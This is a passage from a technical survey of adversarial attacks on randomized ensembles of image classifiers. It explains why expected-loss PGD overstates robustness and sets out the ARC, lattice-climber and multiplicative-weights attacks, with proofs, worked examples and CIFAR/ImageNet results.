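With a single classifier and two labels, a lower score always means a higher cross-entropy, so the problem can arise only with three or more labels. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a linear classifier assigns scores of 1, 0 and 0 to an input whose correct label is the first. With an l2 budget of 0.8, maximizing cross-entropy lowers the correct label's score to 0.2 and leaves the other two at 0, so the classifier still answers correctly. Another perturbation of the same size gives scores of about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier chooses the third label, but the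 cross-entropy is lower (0.92 compared with 0.97). A pool of classifiers adds a second way for this to happen, because the attacker can spread the damage across models as well as labels.

### The opposite mistake with a larger budget

The same pair of classifiers shows that maximizing average cross-entropy can also concentrate the damage too much on one classifier. With the budget raised to 1.7, the perturbation (0, −1.7) lowers both scores to −0.05 and fools both classifiers, which brings expected accuracy to 0. Its average cross-entropy is 0.718. The perturbation (1.02, −1.36) has the same length and a higher average, 0.729, but it gives scores of 1.00 and −0.76, so it fools only the second classifier.

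This time the attack fails because cross-entropy keeps growing after a classifier is wrong, so making the second classifier very wrong raises the average loss more than making both slightly wrong. A loss that stops growing once a classifier is wrong, such as the reverse hinge loss that Perdomo and Singer use, fixes this case but not the earlier one. There, with a budget of 1, maximizing it still leads to (0, −1).

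### An attack on a classifier that may not exist

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved two results in 2022 that explain the failure. The first concerns the direction of each step. For linear classifiers with two labels, coded as +1 and −1, the gradient of the average cross-entropy is

−y(p₁λ₁w₁ + … + pₙλₙwₙ),

where λᵢ is the probability that classifier i currently gives to the wrong label. An ordinary PGD attack on one linear classifier with the weight vector p₁λ₁w₁ + … + pₙλₙwₙ would take exactly the same step. Dbouk and Shanbhag call this an auxiliary classifier. It changes from step to step as the λᵢ change, and it need not be in the pool.

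In the example, both classifiers initially give the wrong label a probability of 0.31. The auxiliary weight vector is therefore half of 0.31 × (w₁ + w₂), or (0, 0.155). A classifier with these weights uses only the vertical coordinate, so the best attack on it moves straight down. That move is less effective against the two real classifiers, each of which is most vulnerable along a line 60 degrees from vertical.

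The second result is that the expected-loss attack is inconsistent. Dbouk and Shanbhag use this term for the whole attack, whereas Tramèr and colleagues use it for the loss. An attack is consistent if it finds an allowed perturbation that lowers expected accuracy whenever one exists and every classifier in the pool labels the original input correctly. This is a weak requirement, since the perturbation only has to fool at least one classifier and need not be the best one.

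The proof uses two classifiers with opposite weight vectors, w and −w, and the same positive bias, each drawn with equal probability. The attack's budget is large enough to fool either one. If the attack starts at a point where both scores are equal, the two gradients sum to zero, so the attack never moves and both classifiers remain correct.

This is enough to prove the theorem, but the counterexample depends on starting the search at the unaltered input, a point where the gradients cancel. From a random start, one score would almost always be slightly lower than the other, and the gradient would push it down further until that classifier failed. The example with w₁ and w₂ is stronger evidence against the attack because the attack fails there wherever the search begins. Dbouk and Shanbhag draw the same kind of geometry for two classifiers, where the attack moves between two successful perturbations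 and reaches neither.

### Better optimization, weaker attack

If the average loss were a good guide for attacks, a more thorough search for perturbations that raise it would lower measured accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested this on pools of two ResNet-20s (small image networks) trained on CIFAR-10 by the method of Pinot and colleagues, which uses ordinary adversarial training for the first network and trains the second on perturbations that fool the first. They ran the expected-loss attack in its basic form, with a random start, and with ten random restarts, keeping the perturbation with the highest average loss.

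| Attack | Accuracy, l-infinity budget 8/255 | Accuracy, l2 budget 128/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 61.10% | 69.21% |
| One random start | 62.80% | 69.28% |
| Ten random restarts | 62.95% | 70.14% |

Measured accuracy rose with each addition, even though the attacker did more work. The paper's own attack, ARC, reduced the accuracy of the same pools to 40.71% and 55.44%, so their true accuracy was far lower than measured.

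The fair comparison is between the last two rows, because ten restarts are guaranteed to reach an average loss at least as high as one random start with the same random seed, while a random start may not reach a higher loss than the basic attack. Between those rows, accuracy rose by 0.15 points under the l-infinity budget and 0.86 under the l2 budget. These changes are small, and the first could easily be chance. Still, restarts should have helped the attacker. If Dbouk and Shanbhag had kept the perturbation with the lowest expected accuracy for each image, instead of the one with the highest loss, adding restarts could not have raised the measured accuracy.

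The draw probabilities may have made the problem worse. In these pools the first network typically answers about 90% of queries. Suppose there are two labels and the second network is already wrong. Raising its loss from 5 to 25 adds 2 to the average loss and changes no answers. Raising the first network's loss from 0.6 to 0.8 adds only 0.18, but it turns a correct answer into a wrong one for 90% of queries. An attacker who keeps the perturbation with the highest average loss would choose to raise the second network's loss.

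### Why the usual checks can miss the problem

Pinot and colleagues tested their defence carefully. Their PGD attack left the ensemble with 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained classifier. They ran the attack three times from random starts and worked through a list of recommended checks. Doubling the iterations to 200 made no difference, nor did adding a constant to the scores. The loss had settled by the end of the search, and accuracy fell to 0 as the budget grew.

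The two-classifier example would pass most of these checks as well. With a budget of 1, extra iterations and restarts lead back to (0, −1), where the loss is stable. Only the budget check would raise suspicion, because from a random start the attack leaves accuracy at 50% for any budget from 1.7 to 5, even though a perturbation straight down would fool both classifiers.

Checks of this kind look mainly for obfuscated gradients, which are too noisy or misleading for an attack to follow. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject noise into a network, and argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the standard list of five warning signs is not conclusive even for this purpose. In a randomized ensemble with known draw probabilities, the attacker can compute the gradient exactly and follow it easily, so a defence can pass every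 test of its gradients even when the attack maximizes the wrong objective.

A more direct check is to compute expected accuracy for every perturbation the search visits and keep the lowest value. The tester should also include perturbations made against each classifier alone. In the example, −w₁ is the strongest attack on the first classifier, so testing it would give the true figure of 50%.

### When the attack works

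The expected-loss attack works well when the classifiers' gradients point in similar directions and the budget is large enough to fool them together. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues explain that the gradient of either version is a combination of the individual gradients with positive weights. This combination is a good direction for attacking every classifier at once if the individual gradients are closely aligned, but otherwise it can point between the regions where the attack would succeed.

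In tests that varied the angle between the weight vectors of two linear classifiers from 0 to 180 degrees, neither the expected-loss attack nor ARC was better at every angle. ARC, which works on one classifier at a time, sometimes missed a small region where a perturbation would have fooled both.

The angle in the worked example is 120 degrees. With the same margins of 0.8 and a budget of 1, the expected-loss attack fools both classifiers at any angle below about 74 degrees. Between about 74 and 130 degrees it fools neither, although the attacker could always fool one. At wider angles, the peak of the average loss moves far enough to one side that an attack from a random start fools one classifier, which is the best possible result. These limits depend on the margins and the budget.

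Real networks can be aligned enough for an attack on the average loss to work. Perdomo and Singer's single-perturbation attack used gradient descent on an average of losses, though with a different surrogate loss from cross-entropy, and cut mean accuracy on five ImageNet networks to 16.2%. These were ordinary pre-trained networks that nobody had trained to differ from one another. Some defences do train classifiers to differ, by pushing their gradients apart. Dbouk and Shanbhag warn that such training can exploit the weakness of the expected-loss attack and artificially raise the measured accuracy of a randomized ensemble.

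## Attacking the average one model at a time

In the example where the expected-loss attack failed, a perturbation aimed at either classifier alone would have halved the system's accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag based their 2022 attack, ARC ("Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers"), on this observation. ARC works through the classifiers one at a time and checks expected accuracy after each step, instead of a surrogate loss.

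### How ARC works

Against linear classifiers, ARC goes through the pool once, in order of draw probability, highest first. It starts with no perturbation and does the following for each classifier:

1. Find the shortest route from the original input across that classifier's boundary. This gives a direction g, of length 1, and a distance ζ, which is the classifier's margin.
2. Multiply g by a step weight β and add it to the current perturbation δ.
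3. Rescale the result so that its size equals the budget ε.
4. Compute the pool's expected accuracy. If it is no higher than before, keep the new perturbation. Otherwise go back to the old one.

In symbols, the candidate at step 3 is ε(δ + βg)/‖δ + βg‖. For the first classifier δ is zero, so the candidate is simply a full-budget step toward the boundary. For later classifiers the weight matters, because too small a step leaves the classifier unfooled. If the margin is smaller than the budget, ARC uses

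β = ε·d/(ε − ζ) + ρ,

where d is the distance from the input as currently perturbed to the classifier's boundary, and ρ is a small constant (5% of the budget in Dbouk and Shanbhag's implementation). The weight is large when the boundary is far from the current point, or when the margin is almost as large as the budget. If the margin exceeds the budget, nothing can fool that classifier and ARC uses a default weight.

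The two classifiers from before have weight vectors (0.866, 0.5) and (−0.866, 0.5), margins of 0.8 and equal draw probabilities, and the l2 budget is 1. The first step gives the perturbation (−0.866, −0.5). The scores become −0.2 and 1.3, so the first classifier is wrong and expected accuracy falls to 50%. For the second classifier, d is 1.3 and β is 1 × 1.3/0.2 + 0.05 = 6.55. After rescaling, the candidate is (0.79, −0.62), with scores of 1.17 and −0.19. The second classifier is now wrong, but the first is right again, so expected accuracy is still 50%, and no perturbation within this budget can lower it further.

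The second step ends in a tie, and the two main papers differ on what ARC does then. Dbouk and Shanbhag's rule accepts a candidate that leaves accuracy unchanged, so ARC would switch to the new perturbation. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe ARC as accepting only strict improvements, so by their description it would keep the old one. The accuracy is the same here, but with more classifiers the choice could affect where the search goes next.

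### Why ARC cannot come away with nothing

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC, unlike the expected-loss attack, is consistent for linear classifiers with two labels.

The proof depends on the formula for β. If some allowed perturbation fools a classifier, its margin ζ must be smaller than the budget ε. Suppose ARC reaches this classifier without having fooled any other. The current perturbation δ has contributed ζ − d of progress toward the boundary (a negative number if it moved the input away), and the new step adds β. The combined perturbation has a size of at most ε + β, so rescaling it to ε multiplies the progress by at least ε/(ε + β). To cross the boundary, the progress after rescaling must exceed ζ, and it is enough that

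ε(β + ζ − d)/(ε + β) > ζ.

Solving for β gives β > ε·d/(ε − ζ). ARC's formula is this bound with an extra ρ, so its β satisfies the inequality and the candidate fools the classifier. ARC never accepts a rise in expected accuracy, so later steps cannot undo the gain.

An attack can be consistent by fooling only one rarely drawn classifier out of ten, but ARC does somewhat better because of the order in which it attacks the classifiers. Its candidate for the most frequently drawn classifier that an allowed perturbation can fool always fools that classifier, so ARC's final result is at least as good as fooling that one alone. The theorem does not guarantee that ARC fools several classifiers at once.

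### From linear classifiers to neural networks

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, and no formula gives the shortest path across it, so ARC replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current input. For each label other than the predicted one, it computes the gap between the two labels' scores and the gradient of that gap with respect to the input. Dividing the gap by the length of the gradient, measured in the norm that matches the budget, estimates the distance to the boundary with that label. ARC then targets the nearest boundary.

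The nearest boundary may not belong to the label with the second-highest score. Suppose a network gives "cat" a score of 2.0, "dog" 1.4 and "truck" 1.0. If the gradient of the cat–dog score difference has length 3 and that of the cat–truck difference has length 10, the boundary with "dog" is about 0.6/3 = 0.2 away and the boundary with "truck" is about 1.0/10 = 0.1 away, so ARC would aim for "truck".

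The approximation is reliable only near the current input, so ARC limits each local step to a chosen size, recomputes the approximation and goes through the pool again. If a network already misclassifies the input, crossing the nearest boundary may restore the correct label. The accuracy check rejects such a step when it makes the pool more accurate. The consistency theorem does not cover networks, because the true boundary may not be where the approximation puts it.

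Checking every label is slow when there are many. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Dbouk and Shanbhag found that checking only four boundaries per network made the evaluation more than 14 times faster without making the attack less accurate.

### Boosted adversarial training under ARC

The main test used pools built by boosted adversarial training (BAT), a method from Pinot and colleagues in which the second model trains on perturbations that fool the first. For larger pools, they suggest training each new model on perturbations made against the whole mixture so far.

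The second model is trained to handle perturbations aimed at the first, but not perturbations aimed at itself. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's CIFAR-10 pool of two ResNet-20s, the second model correctly classified 77.64% of unaltered images but none under direct attack with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The first model's accuracy under PGD was 45.66%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag chose to draw the first model with a probability of about 90% by trying different values against the expected-loss attack. Under that attack, the pool's accuracy was 61.10%, more than 15 points above the single model's 45.66%. Under ARC, the pool's accuracy was 40.71%, about 5 points below the single model's.

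Both attacks ran for 20 iterations. The commands in Dbouk and Shanbhag's published code use a step size of 2/255 for the expected-loss attack and 8/255 for ARC. ARC's step equals the whole budget, which they found worked best for it under l-infinity. The difference in step size is unlikely to explain ARC's advantage, since ARC remained well ahead when they varied the number of iterations, the budget and the draw probabilities. ARC also beat several other attacks, including versions of the widely used C&W attack adapted to the pool.

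Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the test with five network designs on CIFAR-10 and on three other data sets, under both norms. Across these 16 pools, ARC reduced accuracy by 4.28 to 20.39 points more than the expected-loss attack did. The table shows the l-infinity results for the four data sets, with a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

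| Data set | First model alone, PGD | First model alone, ARC | Pool, expected-loss attack | Pool, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55% | 49.01% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 42.36% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 18.36% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 21.03% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

In all 16 cases the pool was less accurate under ARC than the first model alone was under PGD, and Dbouk and Shanbhag concluded that the pools are more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained model. But that comparison uses a stronger attack on the pool than on the single model. ARC also works on single models and lowers their accuracy slightly more than PGD does. When ARC attacks both, the CIFAR-10 pool is only 1.65 points less accurate than its first model, instead of 4.95. Of the eight pools for which Dbouk and Shanbhag report this comparison, seven are still less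 accurate than their first model, by 0.91 to 5.69 points.

The exception is SVHN under l-infinity, where the pool appears to be 3 points better. But a simpler attack would lower the pool's accuracy more than ARC did. The first model fails under attack on about 51% of the images. If the attacker fools it on those images, only the second model can still be right, and the system draws that model about 10% of the time. On the other 49%, the attacker can fool the second model, leaving accuracy at 90%. Overall accuracy is then at most 0.51 × 10% + 0.49 × 90%, or about 49.2%. ARC's figure of 52.01% is therefore at least about 2.8 points too high, and the pool has no clear advantage over the first model.

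A tester could easily have caught the original error with the same arithmetic. On CIFAR-10, the separate PGD results for the two models are enough to show that the pool's accuracy is at most 46.5%, but the accuracy reported under the expected-loss attack was 61.10%. Dbouk and Shanbhag also found that when the system drew the first model at least 80% of the time, attacking only that model worked better than any version of the expected-loss attack.

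Under ARC, accuracy was highest when the system always used the first model, so the second model did not improve it. In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag note that Zhang and colleagues independently broke BAT in 2022.

### A pool trained to fail in different ways

A BAT pool has one robust model and one that always fails under direct attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested a symmetrical pool of three ResNet-20s trained with DVERGE, a method that makes the models in an ensemble rely on different fragile features of an image. Each model correctly classified about 87% of the images perturbed to fool another model, but almost none of those perturbed to fool itself.

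With equal draw probabilities and a budget of 8/255, this pool's accuracy was 43.36% under the expected-loss attack, about the same as a single adversarially trained model's, but 14.88% under ARC.

An accuracy of 14.88% means that, on average, only about 0.45 of the three models classified each image correctly, so a single perturbation must have left all three wrong on at least 55% of the images. This is far below the accuracy of about 60% that an attacker might expect if each perturbation fooled only one model in three. Perturbations aimed at one model rarely fool the others by accident, but a search that takes every model into account can still find one that fools them all.

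When each model in the pool had been adversarially trained separately, ARC was still the stronger attack, but the expected-loss attack came much closer to matching it. The choice of attack matters most when the individual models are weak and the pool's apparent strength comes from the differences between them.

### Perturbations that ARC misses

ARC's large step weight guarantees that it can fool the current classifier, but it can also undo earlier progress. Suppose the two linear classifiers have weight vectors 70 degrees apart, with the same margins of 0.8 and budget of 1. A full-budget step that weights the two directions equally gives both classifiers a score of about −0.02, so it fools both. ARC instead steps toward the first boundary and then gives the second direction a weight of 2.34. The scores become 0.17 and −0.14, so only the second classifier is wrong. The weight is larger than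 needed here because the formula is based on the worst case for how the two steps combine.

Here, only a narrow region of perturbations fools both classifiers. Because of such regions, neither ARC nor the expected-loss attack was better at every angle in the tests by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues. They found the best possible result at each angle by checking whether the two boundaries cross within the budget.

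The same pattern appears with the margins and budget of the running example. The table shows how many of the two classifiers each attack fools. The expected-loss attack uses a random start.

| Angle between weight vectors | Best possible | Expected-loss attack | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 60° | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| About 60° to 74° | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| About 74° to 130° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Above about 130° | 1 | 1 | 1 |

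ARC's errors are less serious here because it always fools at least one classifier when that is possible. But a tester who replaced the expected-loss attack with ARC would get a worse estimate for angles between 60 and 74 degrees. It is safer to run both attacks and keep the more damaging perturbation for each input.

### Which classifiers can fail together

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues looked for an attack that would work at every angle, and began by describing the problem in terms of sets. A classifier's vulnerability region is the set of allowed perturbations that make it wrong. A perturbation in the overlap of several regions fools all of those classifiers. The error rate for a given perturbation is the sum of the probabilities of drawing each classifier it fools, so the attacker wants the overlap with the largest sum.

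The common vulnerability region of a group of classifiers contains the perturbations that fool every classifier in the group and no others. Some groups have no such region, either because no allowed perturbation fools all their members or because every perturbation that does also fools another classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call the remaining groups, ordered by inclusion, the adversarial lattice. Moving up the lattice adds classifiers to the group, which always raises the error rate.

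In one example with four models, each model has perturbations that fool it alone. Other perturbations fool the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {3, 4}, and some fool models 1, 2 and 3 together. The maximal elements of the lattice are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4} and {3, 4}, because no perturbation fools all the models in one of these groups and another model as well.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use the lattice to define three standards for an attack:

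- An attack is **effective** if it raises the error rate whenever some allowed perturbation can. This is nearly the same as consistency, but it also covers inputs that some classifiers get wrong before the attack.
- An attack is **maximal** if it always reaches a group that cannot grow.
- An attack is **optimal** if it always reaches the highest possible error rate.

With equal draw probabilities, an effective attack on the four models might fool only model 2 and leave 75% accuracy. A maximal attack would leave 50% or 25%, depending on which group of models it fooled. An optimal attack would fool models 1, 2 and 3 and leave 25%. If the system drew model 4 for 70% of queries and each of the others for 10%, an optimal attack would instead fool models 1 and 4 or models 3 and 4, and leave 20%.

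ARC is effective for linear classifiers but not maximal, as the 70-degree example shows. The expected-loss attack is neither.

### The lattice climber attack

Gnecco Heredia (2023), in *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers*, first presented an attack that climbs the lattice one classifier at a time. It keeps a list of classifiers that the current perturbation fools, and adds a classifier only if it can fool that one together with everything already on the list. Against linear classifiers with two labels, it works as follows:

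1. Start with no perturbation and an empty list, and put the classifiers in order, usually by draw probability.
2. Add the next classifier to the list provisionally.
3. Starting from the current perturbation, run PGD to reduce the average reverse hinge loss of the classifiers on the list.
4. If the loss reaches zero, keep the new perturbation and leave the classifier on the list. If not, remove the classifier and go back to the previous perturbation.
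5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every classifier has had one turn.

The attack uses Perdomo and Singer's reverse hinge loss, which is the larger of zero and the classifier's score for the correct label. The average loss over the list is therefore zero only when every classifier on it is wrong. For linear classifiers this average is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. PGD with suitable settings will then find a perturbation that makes the average zero whenever an allowed one exists.

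The two original classifiers, 120 degrees apart, show how the list helps. With a budget of 1, PGD quickly fools the first classifier. It then searches for a perturbation that fools both, but no allowed perturbation does. The attack goes back to the perturbation that fools the first classifier, which leaves 50% accuracy, the lowest possible. Without the list, the same loss would have led to (0, −1), which fools neither classifier.

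With a budget of 1.7, a single perturbation can fool both classifiers, but fewer than one in a thousand allowed perturbations do. ARC and the expected-loss attack from a random start both miss them and leave accuracy at 50%. The lattice climber again fools the first classifier, then adds the second. This time PGD can bring the average loss to zero, and accuracy falls to 0%.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the attack is maximal for any finite pool of linear classifiers with two labels. Suppose some rejected classifier could still have joined the final list. Then some perturbation would fool that classifier and everything on the list. The list was no longer than this when the attack rejected the classifier, so the same perturbation would have worked then, and PGD would have found one like it.

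The theorem guarantees that suitable values exist for the step size and number of iterations, but a tester does not know them in advance. If PGD stops too early, the attack may reject a classifier that it could have fooled.

The order in which the attack tries the models can also matter. In the four-model example, suppose the system draws model 4 for 28% of queries and each of the others for 24%. The attack starts with model 4 because it has the highest draw probability. It can then add only one more model, either 1 or 3, so accuracy is 48%. Starting with model 1 and then trying models 2 and 3 would have fooled all three and left accuracy at 28%. Both results are maximal, but only the second is optimal. With two linear classifiers, starting with the more frequently drawn one always gives the optimum.

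Sorting the models by draw probability doesn't determine an order when the probabilities are equal. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues suggest a random order as another reasonable choice, and note that Dbouk and Shanbhag found this useful for ARC.

For neural networks, the attack takes the wrong label with the highest score and tries to raise that score above the correct label's. ARC instead targets the label whose boundary seems nearest. PGD may now fail to bring the loss to zero even when a suitable perturbation exists, so the rule for updating the list is less strict. Whenever the attack finds a perturbation that raises the pool's error rate, it keeps that perturbation and replaces the list with the classifiers the perturbation fools. A network can therefore drop off the list if losing it lets the attack fool others with a higher combined draw probability, and the maximality theorem no longer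 applies.

### The best attack is hard to find

Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time attack is guaranteed to find the optimum for every pool. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any allowed perturbation reaches a given error rate, even with linear classifiers, two labels and equal draw probabilities. Fooling a linear classifier means satisfying one linear inequality, so an attacker who wants to fool as many as possible must find the largest set of inequalities that one point can satisfy, and there may be exponentially many sets to check. Perdomo and Singer had already shown that computing their own optimal attack, on the best surviving model, is NP-hard in general when the number of linear classifiers grows with the number of input dimensions.

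A small pool has few enough groups that a tester could search them all. A pool of five classifiers has 31 non-empty groups, one of eight has 255 and one of 14 has 16,383. If the classifiers are linear, running the convex search on every group would find the true optimum. Searching every group would also make an attack on neural networks more thorough, but the tester couldn't be sure of finding the optimum because each search might fail.

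The lattice climber avoids checking every group, but the number of gradient computations it needs still grows faster with pool size than for the other attacks. It searches with at most one classifier on the list, then at most two, and so on up to all n. If each search takes T iterations, the total is at most T × n(n + 1)/2 gradient computations. The expected-loss attack needs T × n, and ARC needs at most 4 × T × n. The table gives these limits for different pool sizes, with T set to 1.

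| Attack | 3 classifiers | 5 classifiers | 8 classifiers | 14 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-loss attack | 3 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| ARC | 12 | 20 | 32 | 56 |
| Lattice climber | 6 | 15 | 36 | 105 |

For the same number of iterations, the lattice climber's limit is lower than ARC's for pools of up to six classifiers, equal for seven, and higher for eight or more. A fair test therefore has to give more iterations or restarts to the attacks that need less computation.

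### Tests on larger linear pools

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compared the three attacks on random pools of up to 14 linear classifiers in 128 dimensions. They placed the input at the origin, gave each classifier a weight vector with a random direction, and set its margin to the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution. The attack budget was 1, and they repeated the test 1,000 times for each pool size.

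All three attacks became less effective on average as the pool grew. Part of the decline comes from geometry and would occur even with a perfect search. Random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so moving an input toward one classifier's boundary barely moves it toward another's. If the directions were exactly at right angles and every margin were 0.3, fooling n classifiers would take a perturbation of length 0.3 × √n, so a budget of 1 would be enough for 11 classifiers but not for 12.

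The lattice climber caused the highest average error rate at every pool size, including when Gnecco Heredia and colleagues changed the number of dimensions and the distribution of the margins. These tests compare the attacks only with one another, so they do not show how close the lattice climber came to the optimum in larger pools. They also use classifiers for which its inner search has a guarantee. The search has no such guarantee on neural networks, but the lattice climber was still more effective than the other two attacks on most of the CIFAR-10 pools in the same study.

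## Attacking the best surviving model

A single perturbation is enough to lower expected accuracy, but lowering the best model's accuracy can take a mix of several. Perdomo and Singer build this mix by repeatedly attacking the models' weighted average accuracy, changing the weights each time, and collecting the resulting perturbations.

### Reweighting the models round by round

The attacker keeps a weight for each model. The weights act as the draw probabilities of an imaginary defender and need not match the real ones. For one input, the method works as follows:

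1. Give every model the same weight.
2. Find the best response, which is the single perturbation within the budget that fools models with the largest total weight.
3. Multiply the weight of each fooled model by 1 − β, where β is a fixed number of at most 1/2. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds. The randomized attack picks one of the T collected perturbations at random, each with probability 1/T.

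This procedure is called multiplicative weights. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed in the 1990s that it solves games of this kind. A model that survives a round gains weight compared with the fooled ones, so later perturbations are more likely to target it.

In the three-model example, perturbation a fools models 1 and 2, and perturbation b fools model 3. This example takes two rounds with β = 1/2.

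| Round | Weights of models 1, 2, 3 | Weight fooled by a | Weight fooled by b | Attacker uses | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | a | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | b | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The second round is a tie, and the table assumes that the attacker chooses b. If it chose a again, the weight of model 3 would rise to 2/3 and b would be the better choice in round 3. After two rounds, the attacker has chosen a and b once each. Using each half the time gives the best model an accuracy of 50%, the lowest possible in this example.

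The weights also limit how far the attack can be from the optimum. Their averages over the two rounds are 7/24, 7/24 and 5/12. A defender who drew the models with these probabilities would keep an accuracy of at least 5/12 (41.7%) against any perturbation, so no attack can push best-model accuracy below that. An attacker who didn't know the optimum could conclude that it lies between 41.7% and 50%, and stop once this range was narrow enough.

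### How many rounds it takes

If the attack runs against n models for 4(ln n)/d² rounds, rounded up, with β = d/2, it brings the best model's accuracy to within d of the lowest possible. The proof uses λ, the highest error rate that the attacker can guarantee against every draw.

- In every round, the best response fools models with a total weight of at least λ, because no choice of weights can keep the attacker below that.
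- Over all rounds, the imaginary defender's average error rate exceeds that of any single model by at most β + (ln n)/(βT). The weight update guarantees this whatever perturbations the attacker uses.

Each model, including the best survivor, is therefore wrong on at least λ − β − (ln n)/(βT) of the collected perturbations. Setting β = d/2 and T = 4(ln n)/d² makes each of the last two terms d/2.

The number of rounds grows slowly with the size of the pool but quickly with the required precision. Getting within 10 percentage points of the optimum takes 644 rounds for five models and 1,565 for fifty. Getting within 5 points takes 2,576 rounds for five models.

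Perdomo and Singer used only 30 rounds and set β to the square root of (ln n)/T. For five models this makes β about 0.23, and the bound then guarantees only that the result is within 46 points of the optimum, but they found that the method converges much faster in practice. With the same settings, the attack on the three-model example chooses a four times in a row and then alternates between b and a. The total is 17 uses of a and 13 of b, so model 3 survives 56.7% of the time, 6.7 points above the optimum.

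An attacker can often do better by giving the collected perturbations unequal probabilities. A small linear program finds the probabilities that minimize the best model's accuracy. In this example, it would choose a and b equally often, reducing that accuracy to 50%.

### The exact best response for linear models

Step 2 is the hard part. With k possible labels, n models can produce at most kⁿ combinations of answers. For linear models, the inputs that produce a given combination form a convex region with flat sides, so the attacker can find the shortest perturbation into each region by solving a quadratic program, which can be done efficiently. Among the perturbations within the budget, it chooses the one that fools models with the most total weight. Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker only needs a linear program to check whether any allowed perturbation reaches each region.

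Five models and three labels give 243 combinations, each described by ten linear inequalities. With ten labels there would be 100,000 combinations.

The shortest perturbation into each region does not depend on the weights, so the attacker can compute the full list of these perturbations once per image and reuse it in every round. With this list, the attacker could also find the best mix directly with a linear program instead of using multiplicative weights. Multiplicative weights becomes useful when the list is too long to compute, or when the models are neural networks and the attacker can only search for good perturbations.

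An attacker can compute the exact best response to a fixed number of linear models in polynomial time. Perdomo and Singer prove that the problem is NP-hard when the number of models can grow. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some numbers in a list add up to exactly a target B. They turn each number into the probability of drawing a classifier that looks at a single coordinate of the input. An attacker can then fool any chosen subset of the classifiers with a tiny perturbation, so causing an error rate of exactly B means solving subset sum.

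The proof does not quite show that the best response is hard to find. A best response needs the highest error rate, which is easy to reach in this construction because moving every coordinate in the harmful direction fools all the classifiers at once. The later proof by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues fills this gap, because it concerns whether any allowed perturbation can reach a given error rate.

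### The reverse hinge relaxation

To avoid checking every combination, Perdomo and Singer replace the 0-1 loss with the reverse hinge loss, the same loss that the lattice climber later used. For linear models with two labels, the attacker minimizes

p₁·max{s₁(v), 0} + … + pₙ·max{sₙ(v), 0},

where pᵢ is now the current weight of model i and sᵢ(v) is its score for the correct label after perturbation v. This sum is convex, and if each weight vector has length 1, projected gradient descent gets within d of its minimum in about (ε/d)² steps for a budget ε.

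The minimum is also the best response if some allowed perturbation fools every model, because the sum is then zero at that perturbation and no attack can do better. An attacker with such a perturbation doesn't need a mix, so the guarantee covers only inputs on which multiplicative weights is unnecessary.

When no perturbation fools every model, the relaxation can fail badly. Suppose five linear models have weight vectors at right angles to one another, each has a margin of 0.6, and the l2 budget is 1.3. The attacker can fool four models by moving slightly more than 0.6 toward each of their boundaries, which takes a perturbation of length about 1.2. Fooling all five would take about 1.34. With equal weights, the relaxation splits the budget evenly and moves 0.58 toward each boundary, which fools none of them. It does this because the even split has an average loss of 0.019, slightly lower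 than the 0.020 for a perturbation that fools four models and uses the rest of the budget on the fifth.

More rounds do not help because all five models have the same loss, so their weights stay equal and every round produces the same useless perturbation. Best-model accuracy stays at 100%. An attacker using exact best responses would leave out a different model each time and bring best-model accuracy down to 20%.

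For neural networks, and for linear models with more than two labels, Perdomo and Singer use a version of the loss that lies between 0 and 1. Let z be the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. The loss is 2/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) − 1 when z is positive and zero otherwise, including whenever the model is wrong. This version is no longer convex, so the guarantee does not apply.

### Experiments on digits and photographs

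Perdomo and Singer tested the method on the digit classifiers and ImageNet networks described earlier, each time with 100 images that all five models had classified correctly. One set of linear classifiers distinguished the digits 0 and 1, and another distinguished 0, 1 and 2. All of these linear classifiers were more than 97% accurate on unaltered digits. The l2 budget was 2.3 for the first set and 1.3 for the second.

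The ImageNet networks were ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG13, VGG19 and DenseNet161, and the l2 budget was 0.8. For these networks, the attacks on the averaged scores and on single models used a momentum method that won an attack competition in 2017.

In each cell of the table, the first figure is expected accuracy under a uniform draw and the second is best-model accuracy.

| Attack | Two digits | Three digits | ImageNet |
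|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged scores | 33.8% / 65% | 31.4% / 55% | 26.2% / 55% |
| Best attack on one model | 80% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 70.2% / 99% |
| One exact best response | 12.8% / 34% | 12% / 30% | – |
| One approximate best response | – | – | 16.2% / 36% |
| Full method, exact responses | 13.6% / 15% | 13.4% / 16.8% | – |
| Full method, approximate responses | 29.7% / 42% | 34.6% / 52% | 15.12% / 24.2% |

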